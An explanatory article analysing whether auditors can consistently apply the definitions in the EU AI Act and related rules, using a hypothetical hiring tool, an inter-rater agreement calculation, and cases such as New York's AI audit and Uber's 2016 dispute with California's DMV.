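# Can auditors apply the definitions in AI laws and standards?

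## What an auditor needs from a legal definition

An AI audit checks an AI system against a rule, which may come from a statute, a technical standard or a contract. The auditor may be a public inspector, a certification body, a private firm or the company that built the system. Any auditor must first decide whether the rule's terms apply. AI laws attach duties to terms such as "high-risk", "provider", "substantial modification" and "human oversight", and a company owes the duty only if the term applies. Whether an auditor can apply such a term, and reach the same answer as a second auditor, depends on how the legislature defined it and what the auditor can see.

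The main text here is the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which the European Parliament and the Council adopted in 2024. The Act sorts AI systems by risk. At the top level, it bans nine practices, listed in the European Commission's *AI Act* overview, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces. It imposes the most duties for high-risk systems, mostly disclosure duties for chatbots and image generators, and very few duties for the remaining systems. A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI models, the large models on which other companies build products.

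A system is high-risk in either of two cases. The first is when it is a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by the EU safety laws in the Act's Annex I, such as those on medical devices. The second is when its use is listed in Annex III, which includes credit scoring, exam marking and recruitment (the Commission's example is CV-sorting software). Most of the duties fall on the provider, the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. Fewer fall on the deployer, which uses the system under its own authority for non-private purposes.

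### Who checks, and what they may see

The most common auditor is the provider itself. Before a high-risk system goes on sale, it needs a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the Act's requirements. Among the Annex III uses, outside assessors currently have a role only in biometrics, according to recital 43 of the amending Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 on EUR-Lex, the EU's database of legislation. A vendor of hiring software therefore assesses its own product, with full access to it and an interest in the result. A provider may also conclude that its Annex III system poses no significant risk and is therefore not high-risk. It must then document that assessment, register the system and give the assessment to a national authority on request. Providers are thus the first to interpret most of the Act's definitions, and they would bear the cost of a strict interpretation.

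When the Act requires an outside assessor, that assessor is a notified body, an independent organisation that a state has designated to carry out conformity assessments. Under the procedure in the European Commission's *Annex VII* text, the notified body examines the provider's technical documentation and its quality management system, which covers its procedures for design, development and testing. The notified body gets full access to the training, validation and test data where the task requires it. It can demand more evidence or tests and visit the premises where the provider develops the system, and it must run tests itself if the provider's do not satisfy it. It can access the trained model and its parameters only by making a reasoned request, and only after all other reasonable means of checking have proved insufficient. Once the notified body has issued a certificate, the provider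 must report any change that could affect the system's compliance or its intended purpose, which is the use the provider states for it.

Market surveillance authorities are the national bodies that inspect products after they are sold. Marcelin (2026), in *Enforcement of the AI Act*, says they can request documents, evaluate systems and impose fines. Under the European Commission's *Article 74* text, providers of high-risk systems must give these authorities full access to documentation and to the training, validation and test data, remotely where appropriate. To get source code, an authority must show that it needs the code to assess conformity, and that it has exhausted the tests and checks possible with the provider's data and documents or found them insufficient. The authorities also keep the general powers of EU product inspectors, such as unannounced site visits, and Article 74 extends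 those powers to deployers as well as providers.

Which authority inspects an AI system depends on the sector. Financial supervisors generally inspect the AI that banks use in their financial services. Data protection authorities, or bodies with equivalent independence, inspect systems for policing, migration and the courts. The European Data Protection Supervisor inspects the EU's institutions. Article 74 does not assign an authority to hiring software, so each member state picks one.

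The AI Office, part of the European Commission, also acts as a central inspector. It has sole authority over systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying general-purpose model, with exceptions for areas such as regulated products and border control. It also has sole authority over AI inside very large online platforms and search engines. Its officials can enter premises, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. They can order a company to give them access to its AI system and explain it, and a company that refuses can face periodic penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day. If a model developer sold a recruitment tool built on its own model, the AI Office would inspect it, while a national authority would inspect a near-identical tool from a small vendor that licensed the same model. Both inspectors would have to interpret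 "high-risk" the same way.

The Act gives private audit firms no right of access of their own. The AI Office may appoint them to assist it; otherwise they see only what their client agrees to show them.

The law grants these powers, but some countries may not yet have authorities in place to use them. Member states had until 2 August 2025 to designate their authorities, and the European Commission's *Market surveillance authorities under AI Act* page warns that the Commission can open infringement proceedings against those that missed the deadline. Marcelin found that by March 2026 the Commission's list of national contact points covered eight of the 27 member states. The ADAPT Centre's undated map, *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?*, shows no defined structure for Bulgaria or Iceland.

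The access rules also use vague terms, "necessary", "reasonable means" and "insufficient", to set out when an inspector can see the source code or the trained model, and a provider can dispute each of them. An inspector who wants to test a definition against the system's behaviour may first have to win a dispute over one of these terms. Auditors avoid such disputes if they can apply the definition using documents and ordinary records.

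### Which rules apply now

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, has been in force since 27 July 2026. It postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties for Annex III uses from August 2026 to the end of 2027, and it set August 2028 for regulated products. According to recital 40, the legislators did this because technical standards, guidance and the national authorities were late. By October 2026, the standards bodies had published one of the harmonised standards that the Commission had ordered for high-risk systems, according to the updated timeline in the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025).

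| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | General provisions, including the Act's definitions; the first eight bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose models, notified bodies and governance; most penalty provisions |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules, including transparency duties; enforcement of the rules then applicable |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material; marking duty for content generators already on the market before August 2026 |
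| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for Annex III uses, including recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for products under Annex I |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The first four dates have passed. The definitions of "AI system", "provider", "deployer" and "substantial modification" are in Article 3, which has been binding for almost two years, since February 2025. But the rules that classify systems as high-risk, the requirement of human oversight and the main duties of providers and deployers do not apply yet.

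There is therefore no enforcement record yet for the Act's high-risk duties. On 2 August 2026 the AI Office and national authorities began enforcing the Act's bans and its rules on general-purpose models and transparency (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). The first test concerned incidents at AI laboratories (Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). By late November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had happened, where the EU was affected and what the companies had changed in response (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026). The same newsletter covers an open letter from three civil society groups, who complain that the most demanding duties in the EU's frontier AI rules rest on providers' self-declarations and want the EU to build the capacity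 to verify them. None of this tests whether an inspector can recognise a high-risk system or a substantial modification.

Evidence on those words has to come from similar definitions elsewhere. Employers and inspectors have had to apply the definition in New York City's law on automated hiring tools. Data protection authorities and courts have decided when a human has a real part in an automated decision. Vehicle regulators have had to say how much of the driving a car does by itself, and medical device regulators have had to say when a changed device needs a new review. These cases are imperfect substitutes because the wording and the inspectors' powers differ, but they do show how a type of definition works when a company has money at stake in the answer.

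### Four questions for a definition

An auditor can put any legal definition to a four-question test:

1. What fact decides whether the definition fits?
2. Where does the line fall?
3. Who holds the evidence?
4. Would two inspectors with the same evidence give the same answer?

The Act's rule for older systems shows the difference the answers make, because one half of it does well and the other half badly. Under Article 111(2), as amended, a high-risk system already on the market when the high-risk rules start to apply stays outside the Act's duties unless its design later undergoes "significant changes". (Systems intended for public authorities have the 2030 deadline in any case.)

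Under Recital 39 of the amending regulation, the first half depends on the date when the first unit of that type and model went on the EU market or into service. For a recruitment tool, the cutoff is 2 December 2027. The evidence is a contract, an invoice or a deployment record, and both vendor and customer are likely to have a copy. Two inspectors might disagree about whether a pilot counts as putting the tool into service, or whether two versions are the same model, but in most cases they would reach the same answer.

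To identify "significant changes", an inspector has to compare the old design with the new one, but the rule does not specify which differences count. New training data, a new underlying model or a different cut-off score could each qualify. The evidence is in the provider's development records, so the inspector depends on the provider for the facts in dispute. Two competent inspectors could read the same change log and disagree without either making an identifiable mistake.

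A definition can pass some of the questions and fail others. A rule based on how long a reviewer spends on each file would rest on a clear fact and could set a clear threshold, but an inspector couldn't apply it if nobody logged the time. A poor score does not by itself make a definition bad law. Legislators sometimes choose a broad word because they cannot foresee the cases, and courts may narrow it over the years, but that doesn't help an auditor who has to sign a report next month.

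### Measuring agreement

The fourth question can be answered with a number. Suppose two inspectors classify the same 100 systems. They agree that 30 are high-risk and 40 are not. They disagree about the other 30, with each inspector calling 15 of them high-risk.

| | Inspector B: high-risk | Inspector B: not high-risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector A: high-risk | 30 | 15 | 45 |
| Inspector A: not high-risk | 15 | 40 | 55 |
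| Total | 45 | 55 | 100 |

The inspectors agree on 70 of 100 systems, so raw agreement is 0.70. Some of that agreement would occur even if neither inspector looked at the systems. Each inspector calls 45% of systems high-risk. If they assigned labels at random in those proportions, both would say "high-risk" in 0.45 × 0.45 = 0.2025 of cases and both would say "not high-risk" in 0.55 × 0.55 = 0.3025. Chance agreement is the sum, 0.505.

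Cohen's kappa, the usual statistic for this purpose, takes the agreement beyond chance and divides it by the most that was available beyond chance:

kappa = (0.70 − 0.505) / (1 − 0.505) = 0.195 / 0.495 ≈ 0.39

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. These inspectors' kappa is about 0.4. The table shows 60 systems that at least one inspector called high-risk, and the two inspectors disagreed on 30 of them. The legal duties of those 30 providers would depend on which inspector assessed their system.

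Correcting for chance agreement matters most when a category is rare. If two inspectors each flag 5 of the same 100 systems, with no overlap, they still agree on the 90 that neither flagged, so raw agreement is 0.90. Chance agreement is 0.905, so kappa is slightly below zero. A regulator who published only the 90% figure would make the definition look reliable, even though the inspectors never agreed on a positive case.

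High agreement shows that inspectors are consistent, but they can be consistently wrong. Two inspectors who learned from the same faulty checklist will misclassify the same systems, and their agreement score will still be close to 1. Agreement is still necessary for a workable definition, because when two inspectors contradict each other about a system, at least one of them is wrong.

### A hiring case

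In a hypothetical case for testing the definitions, a vendor sells a tool that scores job applicants, and an employer uses it on 400 applications for a post. The employer's recruiter opens only the 40 highest-scoring applications, spends a median of 20 seconds on each, and changes two outcomes. Later, the employer retrains the tool on its own past hires.

No human looked at 360 of the applicants, nine in every ten. If 20 seconds per file was typical, the recruiter spent a little over 13 minutes reading the other 40. These facts support more than one accurate description. The employer can say that a person reviewed every shortlisted candidate and overruled the machine twice, while a rejected applicant can say that the score alone decided the matter for everyone below fortieth place.

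The evidence is also split between the vendor and the employer. The vendor has the original model, the training data, the technical documentation and the instructions for use. The employer has the applications, any record the software kept of which files the recruiter opened and for how long, the two changed outcomes, and the data on past hires used in the retraining. No notified body would have examined the tool before it went on sale, because it doesn't involve biometrics. A national inspector who arrived after December 2027 would start from the vendor's own assessment, which describes the tool as sold, before the employer retrained it.

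## Is it an AI system, and how autonomous is it?

If the vendor's scoring tool is not an "AI system", the AI Act does not apply to it, however it affects the 400 applicants. An inspector starts with Article 3(1), which defines the term. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) split that definition into seven elements. The Commission approved a first version on 6 February 2025, four days after the definition began to apply, and adopted the final text in July. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the definition means.

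| Element of Article 3(1) | How the Commission reads it | What it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-based system | Runs on hardware and software, even quantum or biological computers | Nothing that computes |
| Varying levels of autonomy | Has some independence from human involvement | Systems that people operate entirely by hand |
| May exhibit adaptiveness | Can learn while in use, but need not | Nothing |
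| Explicit or implicit objectives | Has goals that a developer coded or that its behaviour reveals | Almost nothing |
| Infers how to generate outputs | Uses machine learning, or reasons from encoded knowledge | Software that only executes human-written rules, and some simple statistics |
| Predictions, content, recommendations or decisions | Four broad kinds of output | Very little |
| Can influence physical or virtual environments | Affects objects, data flows or digital spaces | Very little |

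Whether a system counts as AI depends almost entirely on the element in the fifth row. Conventional software may satisfy all the others, as Poretschkin and Naeven (2026) point out in *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?*, following the legal scholar Philipp Hacker.

### Autonomy with almost no threshold

Recital 12, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, describes autonomy as "some degree of independence" from human involvement. The European Commission reads this as excluding only systems designed to run under full manual control. A system that produces its output by itself still qualifies, even if a person types in every input. The hiring tool would therefore count as autonomous even if the recruiter uploaded each CV by hand, read all 400 and ignored the scores.

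A narrower reading is possible because the Commission adds that no human should have "explicitly and exactly specified" the output. A spreadsheet formula calculates a total without help, but the person who wrote it specified exactly how. Poretschkin and Naeven argue that if the phrase excludes the formula, autonomy means nearly the same as inference. If it doesn't, autonomy just means automation, which ordinary software has too. Neither reading gives an inspector a separate test for autonomy. Shrishak (2025), in *EU's AI Act*, complains that the guidelines don't even settle whether "varying levels" includes zero.

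The Commission asks for "some reasonable degree" of independence but gives no scale for measuring it. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) finds similar wording, about varying degrees of autonomy, in the definitions of the OECD, South Korea's AI law and the ISO's standard on AI terminology, among others. A company that moves to another jurisdiction will often still have no scale.

### What counts as inference

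Under Recital 12, inference includes the ability to derive models or algorithms from data, and systems that run only on rules that people wrote are excluded. The easy cases include a CV ranker that learned from 10,000 past hiring decisions, which infers, and a filter that rejects everyone without a driving licence, which does not.

Rule-based systems are harder to classify, because the Act also covers "logic- and knowledge-based approaches". The European Commission counts early medical expert systems as AI, although their knowledge came from doctors rather than data, but it excludes software that follows fixed, human-programmed rules. A hiring tool with 300 rules written by recruiters could fit either description, depending on whether an inspector thinks combining those rules amounts to reasoning.

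Simple statistical methods are the hardest to classify. The Commission accepts that some systems infer in a narrow way, but it excludes them for their "limited capacity to analyse patterns and adjust autonomously their output". *Self-Service or Not?* (Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner, 2026) notes that nobody has defined "limited capacity". The Commission's examples of excluded systems fall under mathematical optimisation, basic data processing, classical heuristics and simple prediction. It suggests long-established use, or performance that a basic statistical rule could match, as signs that a system belongs in this group. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025), objects that a technique's age is irrelevant to whether it infers. It also finds that the guidelines contradict recital 12. Under recital 12, the capacity to infer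 goes beyond basic data processing, but the guidelines describe methods that can infer without going beyond it.

The dispute has centred on logistic regression, a formula that weights each input and converts the weighted sum into a probability, such as the chance that a borrower will default. Banks have long used it for credit scoring, and they campaigned to keep it out of the Act. *Inside the financial sector's uphill battle to escape the EU's AI Act* (Bertuzzi, 2024) reported that the Commission had told member states it considered such techniques AI. Two months later the guidelines listed linear and logistic regression among the excluded methods, as the financial sector had requested, according to *AI developers, users see guidelines on EU’s definition of AI system* (Bertuzzi, 2025).

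That did not end the argument, because the exclusion covers systems "used to improve mathematical optimisation" or to speed up established methods. The Association of German Banks takes this to exempt the regressions in its members' credit checks. ICCL takes it to exempt a regression only when it makes another calculation more efficient, so a regression that evaluates people would still fall under the Act. Both organisations have an interest in the answer, so the supervisors' uncertainty is better evidence that the text is unclear. Singh, Schupbach and colleagues (2025), writing from the European Central Bank and two national central banks, noted in *AI's impact on banking* that there was "no clarity yet". In March 2026 the European Central Bank (2026) asked legislators to expressly exclude these models from the high-risk category for credit scoring, because a limited and stable set of parameters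 fully explains them.

The law firm Linklaters, in *EU*, doubts that the grey area matters much in practice, because the Act's heavy duties apply to only a few kinds of use. That is a fair point about most software, but credit scoring and recruitment are both on the high-risk list. For a simple scoring model in either field, whether any of those duties apply can depend on the definition.

### Two scorecards that look the same

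Poretschkin and Naeven tried to replace the yes-or-no question with a scale of how far data shape a system:

- **Level 0:** people fix everything in advance.
- **Level 1:** data set the numbers in a formula whose form people chose, as in plain logistic regression.
- **Level 2:** data also select among options that people listed, such as which inputs to use.
- **Level 3:** data build the structure itself, as in a decision tree.
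- **Level 4:** data determine the features the system works with, as in a neural network.

They then built two credit scorecards from one public dataset of 150,000 borrowers, both ending in a logistic regression. For one scorecard, an algorithm divided income and other variables into bands, and another automated step chose which variables to use. For the other, a person did both using tables of default rates. The scorecards performed almost identically, at 0.852 and 0.850 on a measure of ranking accuracy where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The automated scorecard gave borrowers 8 points for no minor late payments, −13 for one and −28 for two or more; the hand-built one gave 8, −14 and −29.

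Even so, the study puts the automated scorecard at Level 3, which it treats as AI, and the hand-built one at Level 1, which may fall outside the Act. An inspector who saw only the finished scorecards would have little evidence of how each was built. The income bands offer a clue, since the algorithm split at 3,332.5 and the person at 3,000, but a split point can be rounded afterwards. The development records would show which method was used, but the provider holds them. A provider could also exploit the levels by having an analyst replace all the algorithm's split points and pick the variables by hand, which lowers the scorecard to Level 1 with little loss of accuracy on these figures. Merging two of the algorithm's bands would not change the level.

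The scale makes borderline cases comparable, which is useful, but it cannot say where the legal line falls. Levels 1 and 2 remain open.

One study offers some evidence of how people without legal training apply the definition. Schnitzer and colleagues built a web tool that led 78 employees of a large industrial company through the Act's classification rules. In the 11 sessions the team observed, users often found it hard to decide whether their system was an AI system. The sessions predated the guidelines, which may have since removed some of that difficulty. Because participants classified their own systems, the study cannot show how often two people would agree about the same one.

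### An audit that met the same problem

New York State has already had disagreements of this kind. In April 2025, State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli published an audit of AI at four state agencies. The state's policy defines AI broadly. *New York Is Struggling to Track Its Own AI Use* (Zou, 2026) summarizes the definition as any machine-based system that directly affects the public by making predictions, recommendations or decisions.

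The Department of Motor Vehicles used facial recognition to catch licence fraud and had exempted it from its AI controls, against the view of the state's technology office, according to Government Technology's *New York State Needs Better AI Governance, Report Says*. In an interview for WRGB's *Comptroller*, deputy comptroller Tina Kim called the department's AI programme probably the best of the four. But the department had written its own definition of AI that excluded facial recognition, and it still disagreed with the Comptroller after the audit.

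The Office for the Aging gave older people a voice-activated companion device to reduce loneliness. *DiNapoli Audit Warns of Gaps in AI Oversight* (Werner, 2025) reports that staff were unsure whether the AI policy covered the device. The office later told the auditors that it had not known of the policy and that the policy did not apply. At the Department of Transportation, the auditors themselves could not tell whether one pilot system was AI. Kim said the auditors had advised the department to ask the technology office.

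Agencies began reporting their AI to the technology office in March 2025, shortly before the audit came out, and the state published the first inventory that December. Zou found that 13 of roughly 100 agencies had reported 19 programs. The inventory included the companion robots. The motor vehicles department listed two other tools but left out facial recognition. Two agencies use Dataminr, a threat-monitoring service, but only the homeland security department's use appears. Agencies can ask to withhold a tool for safety or privacy reasons, so a missing tool doesn't prove that an agency read the definition differently. The policy also had no enforcement mechanism (*State audit warns of major gaps in oversight as AI spreads*, 2025), so an agency lost little by deciding that its software was not AI.

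### "Autonomous" on California's roads

A company had much more at stake in California in 2016. Since September 2014, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had had rules in force for testing autonomous vehicles with a human driver on board. State law, as quoted by Fortune (2016), defined an autonomous vehicle by its "capability" to drive "without the active physical control or monitoring of a natural person". According to JD Supra, anyone testing one on public streets had to have a permit and insurance and report extensive data.

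On 14 December 2016, Uber began carrying passengers in San Francisco in self-driving cars without a permit, with a driver and an engineer in the front seats. The California DMV's chief counsel told the company in a letter that it was breaking the law (quoted in Transport Topics, *California DMV Calls Uber's San Francisco Self-Driving Cars Illegal*). Anthony Levandowski, who ran Uber's self-driving work, replied that the cars were not autonomous under the state's own definition because they could not drive without monitoring, Fortune reported. He compared them to cars with Tesla's Autopilot, which thousands of Californians already drove without a permit, according to *Uber's DMV showdown is a make or break for self-driving cars* (Blum, 2016).

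Uber and the California DMV agreed that the cars steered, braked and changed lanes, and that a person had to watch them. They disagreed over the word "capability". Uber took it to mean the ability to drive safely with nobody watching. A prototype lacks that ability almost by definition, so on that reading hardly any test car would have needed a test permit. The DMV had written its testing rules for cars with a driver on board, and it did not accept that having a driver exempted a car from them. Techdirt's *Uber And California DMV Fight Over Definition Of Self-Driving Cars* (2016) sided with Uber on the plain wording and accused the DMV of stretching its rule after the fact. The wording did give Uber a real argument, though 20 other companies had taken out permits.

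No court decided the question. The California Attorney General (2016) demanded that Uber remove the cars, and the DMV revoked their registrations a week after the launch. Uber moved the cars to Arizona and obtained a California permit in 2017. Under DMV testing rules that took effect in 2018, a car's status as an autonomous test vehicle no longer depends on whether a company employee is monitoring it, so an inspector can apply the rule from outside the car.

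### What the driving levels let an inspector see

Regulators and carmakers usually describe automation with the six levels of J3016, a standard from the engineering body SAE International.

| SAE level | Who drives |
|---|---|
| 0 | The person; the car may warn or brake briefly |
| 1 | The person, with sustained help on either steering or speed |
| 2 | The car steers and controls speed; the person watches the road throughout |
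| 3 | The car does all the driving in set conditions; the person takes over when it requests this |
| 4 | The car does all the driving in set conditions and can reach a safe stop without help |
| 5 | The car drives anywhere a person could |

These levels are far more concrete than "varying levels of autonomy". On a test track, an inspector can check whether a car steers and brakes at the same time, whether it asks the driver to take over, and what it does if the driver ignores the request. The most important boundary, between Levels 2 and 3, is harder to observe because it depends on whose job it is to watch the road. A Level 2 car and a Level 4 prototype with a safety driver can behave identically in traffic. Under the standard, the level reflects the maker's design intent, and no set of tests can conclusively verify it, so inspectors have to rely on the maker's description to tell which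 side of the boundary a car is on.

Tesla, for example, classed its driver assistance as Level 2, which kept its customers' cars outside California's rules for autonomous vehicles, and sold the features as "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving". In 2022 the DMV accused Tesla of misleading buyers with those names, and in December 2025 the DMV adopted a judge's finding that the marketing was deceptive. The case depended on the words in Tesla's advertising and what the features could do under Tesla's own classification. Both were on record, and the DMV did not have to prove that the cars belonged at a higher level.

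### Levels for software agents

Researchers have proposed similar scales for AI agents (software that plans and takes actions such as sending emails or running code) but have not agreed on one. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) notes that the field has no standard way to measure an agent's autonomy, and proposes five levels, from automating a single task to performing all tasks without oversight. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) argues that people give up more control at higher levels of autonomy.

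*Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) stays closest to the driving levels, with a scale from L0 to L5. At L3, an agent can decide for itself when to hand control back to a person. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) applied this scale to agents that sent email, executed commands and managed files on their own. It placed them at L2 because they could not reliably recognise when a task was beyond them. This ability is sensible to measure, but using it to set the autonomy level gives regulators an odd result. An agent that acts freely without knowing its limits gets a lower level than a more cautious one, though it probably needs closer supervision.

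*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines five levels that are easier to check. They describe the user's role, from operating the agent at the lowest level to only observing it at the highest. The paper treats autonomy as a design choice, separate from capability. In its example, the same agent gets the same research request at every level, and only the user's involvement changes. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) similarly rates what an agent can do separately from what an organisation allows it to do. Yet most evaluations of agent autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), and a benchmark score does not show whether anyone has to approve an agent's actions.

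For an auditor, permission is the better basis. Settings show which actions an agent may take without approval, and logs show which it took. If an employer let an agent email rejections directly, two inspectors with the same settings and logs should agree about that. They would have to check the period in question, though, since an employer can switch off an approval step in a minute. A carmaker can assign one level to a feature, but an agent's level belongs to a particular deployment at a particular time. (Who answers for the agent is a matter for the definitions of provider and deployer.)

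### The hiring tool

Under Article 3(1), the tool counts as autonomous if it produces a score by itself. The autonomy required is close to zero, and anyone can check for it by watching the tool run. Two inspectors would almost always agree, but we would learn little from their agreement. If both called all 100 systems in a sample autonomous, chance agreement would also be 100%, and kappa would be undefined (zero divided by zero). The recruiter's 20 seconds per file don't affect this decision, but they matter later, for human oversight.

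Whether the tool meets the inference criterion depends on how far data shaped the way it turns an application into a score. The employer retrained it on past hires, so at least some of its numbers came from data, and it can't be a purely hand-written checklist. If it contains a neural network, two inspectors should both call it an AI system. If it is a logistic regression with inputs chosen by the vendor's staff, they could disagree, one following the German banks and the other the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, while citing the same paragraph of the guidelines. They would need the vendor's development records and the employer's retraining log to find out which kind of tool it is.

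## Is the system high-risk?

Assume that the vendor's scoring tool is an AI system. Most of the AI Act's duties still apply only if the tool is high-risk, and Article 6 decides that. An inspector can work through the article as a series of questions:

1. Is the system a product under one of the EU safety laws in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product, and does that law require a third-party conformity assessment? If so, the system is high-risk.
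2. If not, does its intended purpose include a use on the Annex III list? If it doesn't, the system is not high-risk.
3. If it does, does the system profile people? If so, it is high-risk.
4. If it doesn't, does it meet one of the four exemptions in Article 6(3)? If so, the provider may treat it as not high-risk, but has to record its reasons and register the system. Otherwise it is high-risk.

The main guide to these questions is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May. The initial deadline was February, according to *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* (Duball, 2026). The Commission does not appear to have adopted a final version by early December. Like the guidelines on the definition of an AI system, a final version would not be binding. The draft predates the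 Digital Omnibus of July 2026, so part of it explains a definition that has since changed.

### Products and safety components

Annex I lists 20 laws, by Schnitzer and colleagues' count, on subjects such as toys, lifts, medical devices, gas appliances and cars. An inspector therefore has to know which of these laws, if any, covers the product, and then whether that law requires an outside body to assess it.

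The second point is easy to misapply because some product laws let a manufacturer skip assessment by an outside body if it follows harmonised standards. In the European Commission's view, a toymaker that takes this option can still have a high-risk system, because the choice of procedure doesn't change the class. Recital 20 of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus, confirms that manufacturers keep the option. So an inspector who finds no certificate from a notified body can't conclude that the system falls outside the high-risk rules without checking the product law.

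"Safety component" is harder to apply. Under the Act's original definition, a component qualified if it fulfilled a safety function, or if its failure or malfunction would endanger people's health and safety, or property. The European Commission treats these as two tests that require different evidence. An inspector applies the first by reading the provider's instructions, technical documentation and advertising to find out what the system is for. The second requires the system's architecture and an analysis of how it can fail, and relies less on the provider's description of its purpose.

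The Commission's borderline example is AI that makes a household gas appliance burn more efficiently. Although saving energy is not a safety function, the AI is a safety component if the appliance's design means that a fault in the AI could lead to carbon monoxide, a fire or an explosion. AI that schedules the heating around a family's habits is not a safety component, because a fault would cause only discomfort or a higher bill.

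Under a footnote in the draft, thermostats, smart door locks and child locks may still be safety components, depending on their design and on whether children or vulnerable people are likely to use them. The draft also requires more than a theoretical possibility of danger, but it doesn't specify how likely the danger must be. Two inspectors could accept the same failure analysis of a thermostat and still disagree about whether a cold bedroom in January is a discomfort or a hazard.

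In recital 7 of the Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council also concede that the definition was not clear enough for providers to tell whether their systems were safety components. They amended it and explain in the recital that a safety function must be part of the purpose the provider sets for the system. Systems intended solely for user assistance, performance optimisation, convenience or similar purposes don't have a safety function. This makes the first test easier to apply because an inspector can find the answer in the provider's documents, although the provider writes them. The recital contains no comparable guidance on how likely or how serious a failure has to be. An inspector should work from the amended Article 3(14) and treat the draft's product examples with some caution until the Commission updates them.

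The Omnibus also moved machinery, a large group of products, to Section B of Annex I, where most of the Act's high-risk duties do not apply directly. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, the Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules, and these should apply by 2 August 2028. An inspector of factory robots will have to look for the duties in the machinery rules.

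### Uses on the Annex III list

Annex III covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Only specific uses within each area count. In employment, one entry covers systems for recruiting or selecting people, "in particular" to target job advertisements, analyse and filter applications, or evaluate candidates.

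According to the European Commission, only the system's intended purpose matters at this step, not whether anyone has used the system yet or how much a human takes part. A provider can't take a recruitment tool off the list by requiring a person to approve every result. Human oversight is one of the duties that come with high-risk status, so it would be odd if promising oversight removed that status.

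An inspector can start with documents, many of them public, because the provider sets out a system's intended purpose in its instructions for use, sales materials, statements and technical documentation. If a vendor advertises "rank your applicants in minutes", the system is intended to rank applicants, which is a high-risk use.

General-purpose tools are harder to classify because their providers may not mention recruitment. If a provider presents a tool as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission counts those uses as part of the tool's purpose, particularly where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. A line in the terms of service is not enough to exclude them if the provider promotes them elsewhere. For example, if a company prohibits the use of its writing assistant in hiring but its website shows a recruiter sorting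 CVs with it, hiring would still count as part of the tool's purpose.

This rule closes an obvious loophole, but it fits poorly with the Act's definition of intended purpose. The Act distinguishes a system's intended purpose from "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which the draft describes as outside the intended purpose. Yet the draft relies on foreseeability to decide what the provider intended. If a provider clearly bans the use of its assistant for hiring and advertises it neutrally, but has thousands of recruiters among its customers, an inspector could argue either that the assistant is high-risk or that it is not.

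Some entries also depend on whether the system evaluates "natural persons", meaning humans rather than companies. The Commission says in its draft that sole traders count as natural persons even in their commercial activity. But in its example of a credit score for the owner of a business that is not a legal entity, it says the system does not evaluate a natural person if it uses only business data. An inspector who relied on the general statement could classify the same credit tool differently from one who relied on the example.

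### Four ways off the list

A provider whose system falls under Annex III can still avoid high-risk status under Article 6(3) by meeting any one of four exemptions. These exemptions do not apply to systems that are high-risk through the product route. The examples below follow the European Commission's draft.

| Exemption | Could qualify | Would not qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Labelling evidence "useful" or "less useful" |
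| Improving finished human work | Flagging contradictions in a finished document | Proposing a substantially different decision |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions | Checking completed benefit decisions for departures from earlier practice | Drawing criteria from past decisions and proposing a new assessment |
| Preparatory task | Showing an official the relevant law | Recommending an outcome for the case |

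The Commission treats the four exemptions as exhaustive and says that providers must interpret them narrowly. It rules out any separate assessment of whether the system poses a significant risk. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, read the article more loosely, treating the exemptions as some of the signs that a system poses no significant risk. They say that neither the Act nor the Commission's guidelines contain a method for calculating that risk, and they warn of "risk hacking" if providers choose the method themselves. The Commission's reading is better for an inspector, who can compare a system with four descriptions instead of estimating the probability of harm to a fundamental right.

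Auditors still have to use judgment, though. The draft also requires that an exempt system not "materially influence" the outcome of a decision, and nobody has set a threshold for that. A preparatory task is judged by its role in the process and how close it comes to the final human decision. Recruitment software is put on the list in the first place if it "appreciably influences" decision-making. The draft doesn't explain how an appreciable influence differs from a material one, or whether it does.

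A small difference in what a system does can change whether it is high-risk. In one of the Commission's examples, a recruiter gives an AI system a list of tasks and required qualifications, and the system writes them up as a job description. The system is exempt because this is a narrow procedural task. If the system chooses the qualifications itself from a general description of the post, it is high-risk, because those qualifications affect who can get the job.

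Whether the system is high-risk depends on who chose the qualifications, which is a good fact for an inspector to work with. But suppose a recruiter enters five requirements and the system returns six, having added "fluent English". The finished advertisement doesn't show where the sixth came from, so the inspector would also need the recruiter's input. The inspector would then have to decide whether the vendor designed the tool to add requirements or the tool made a mistake.

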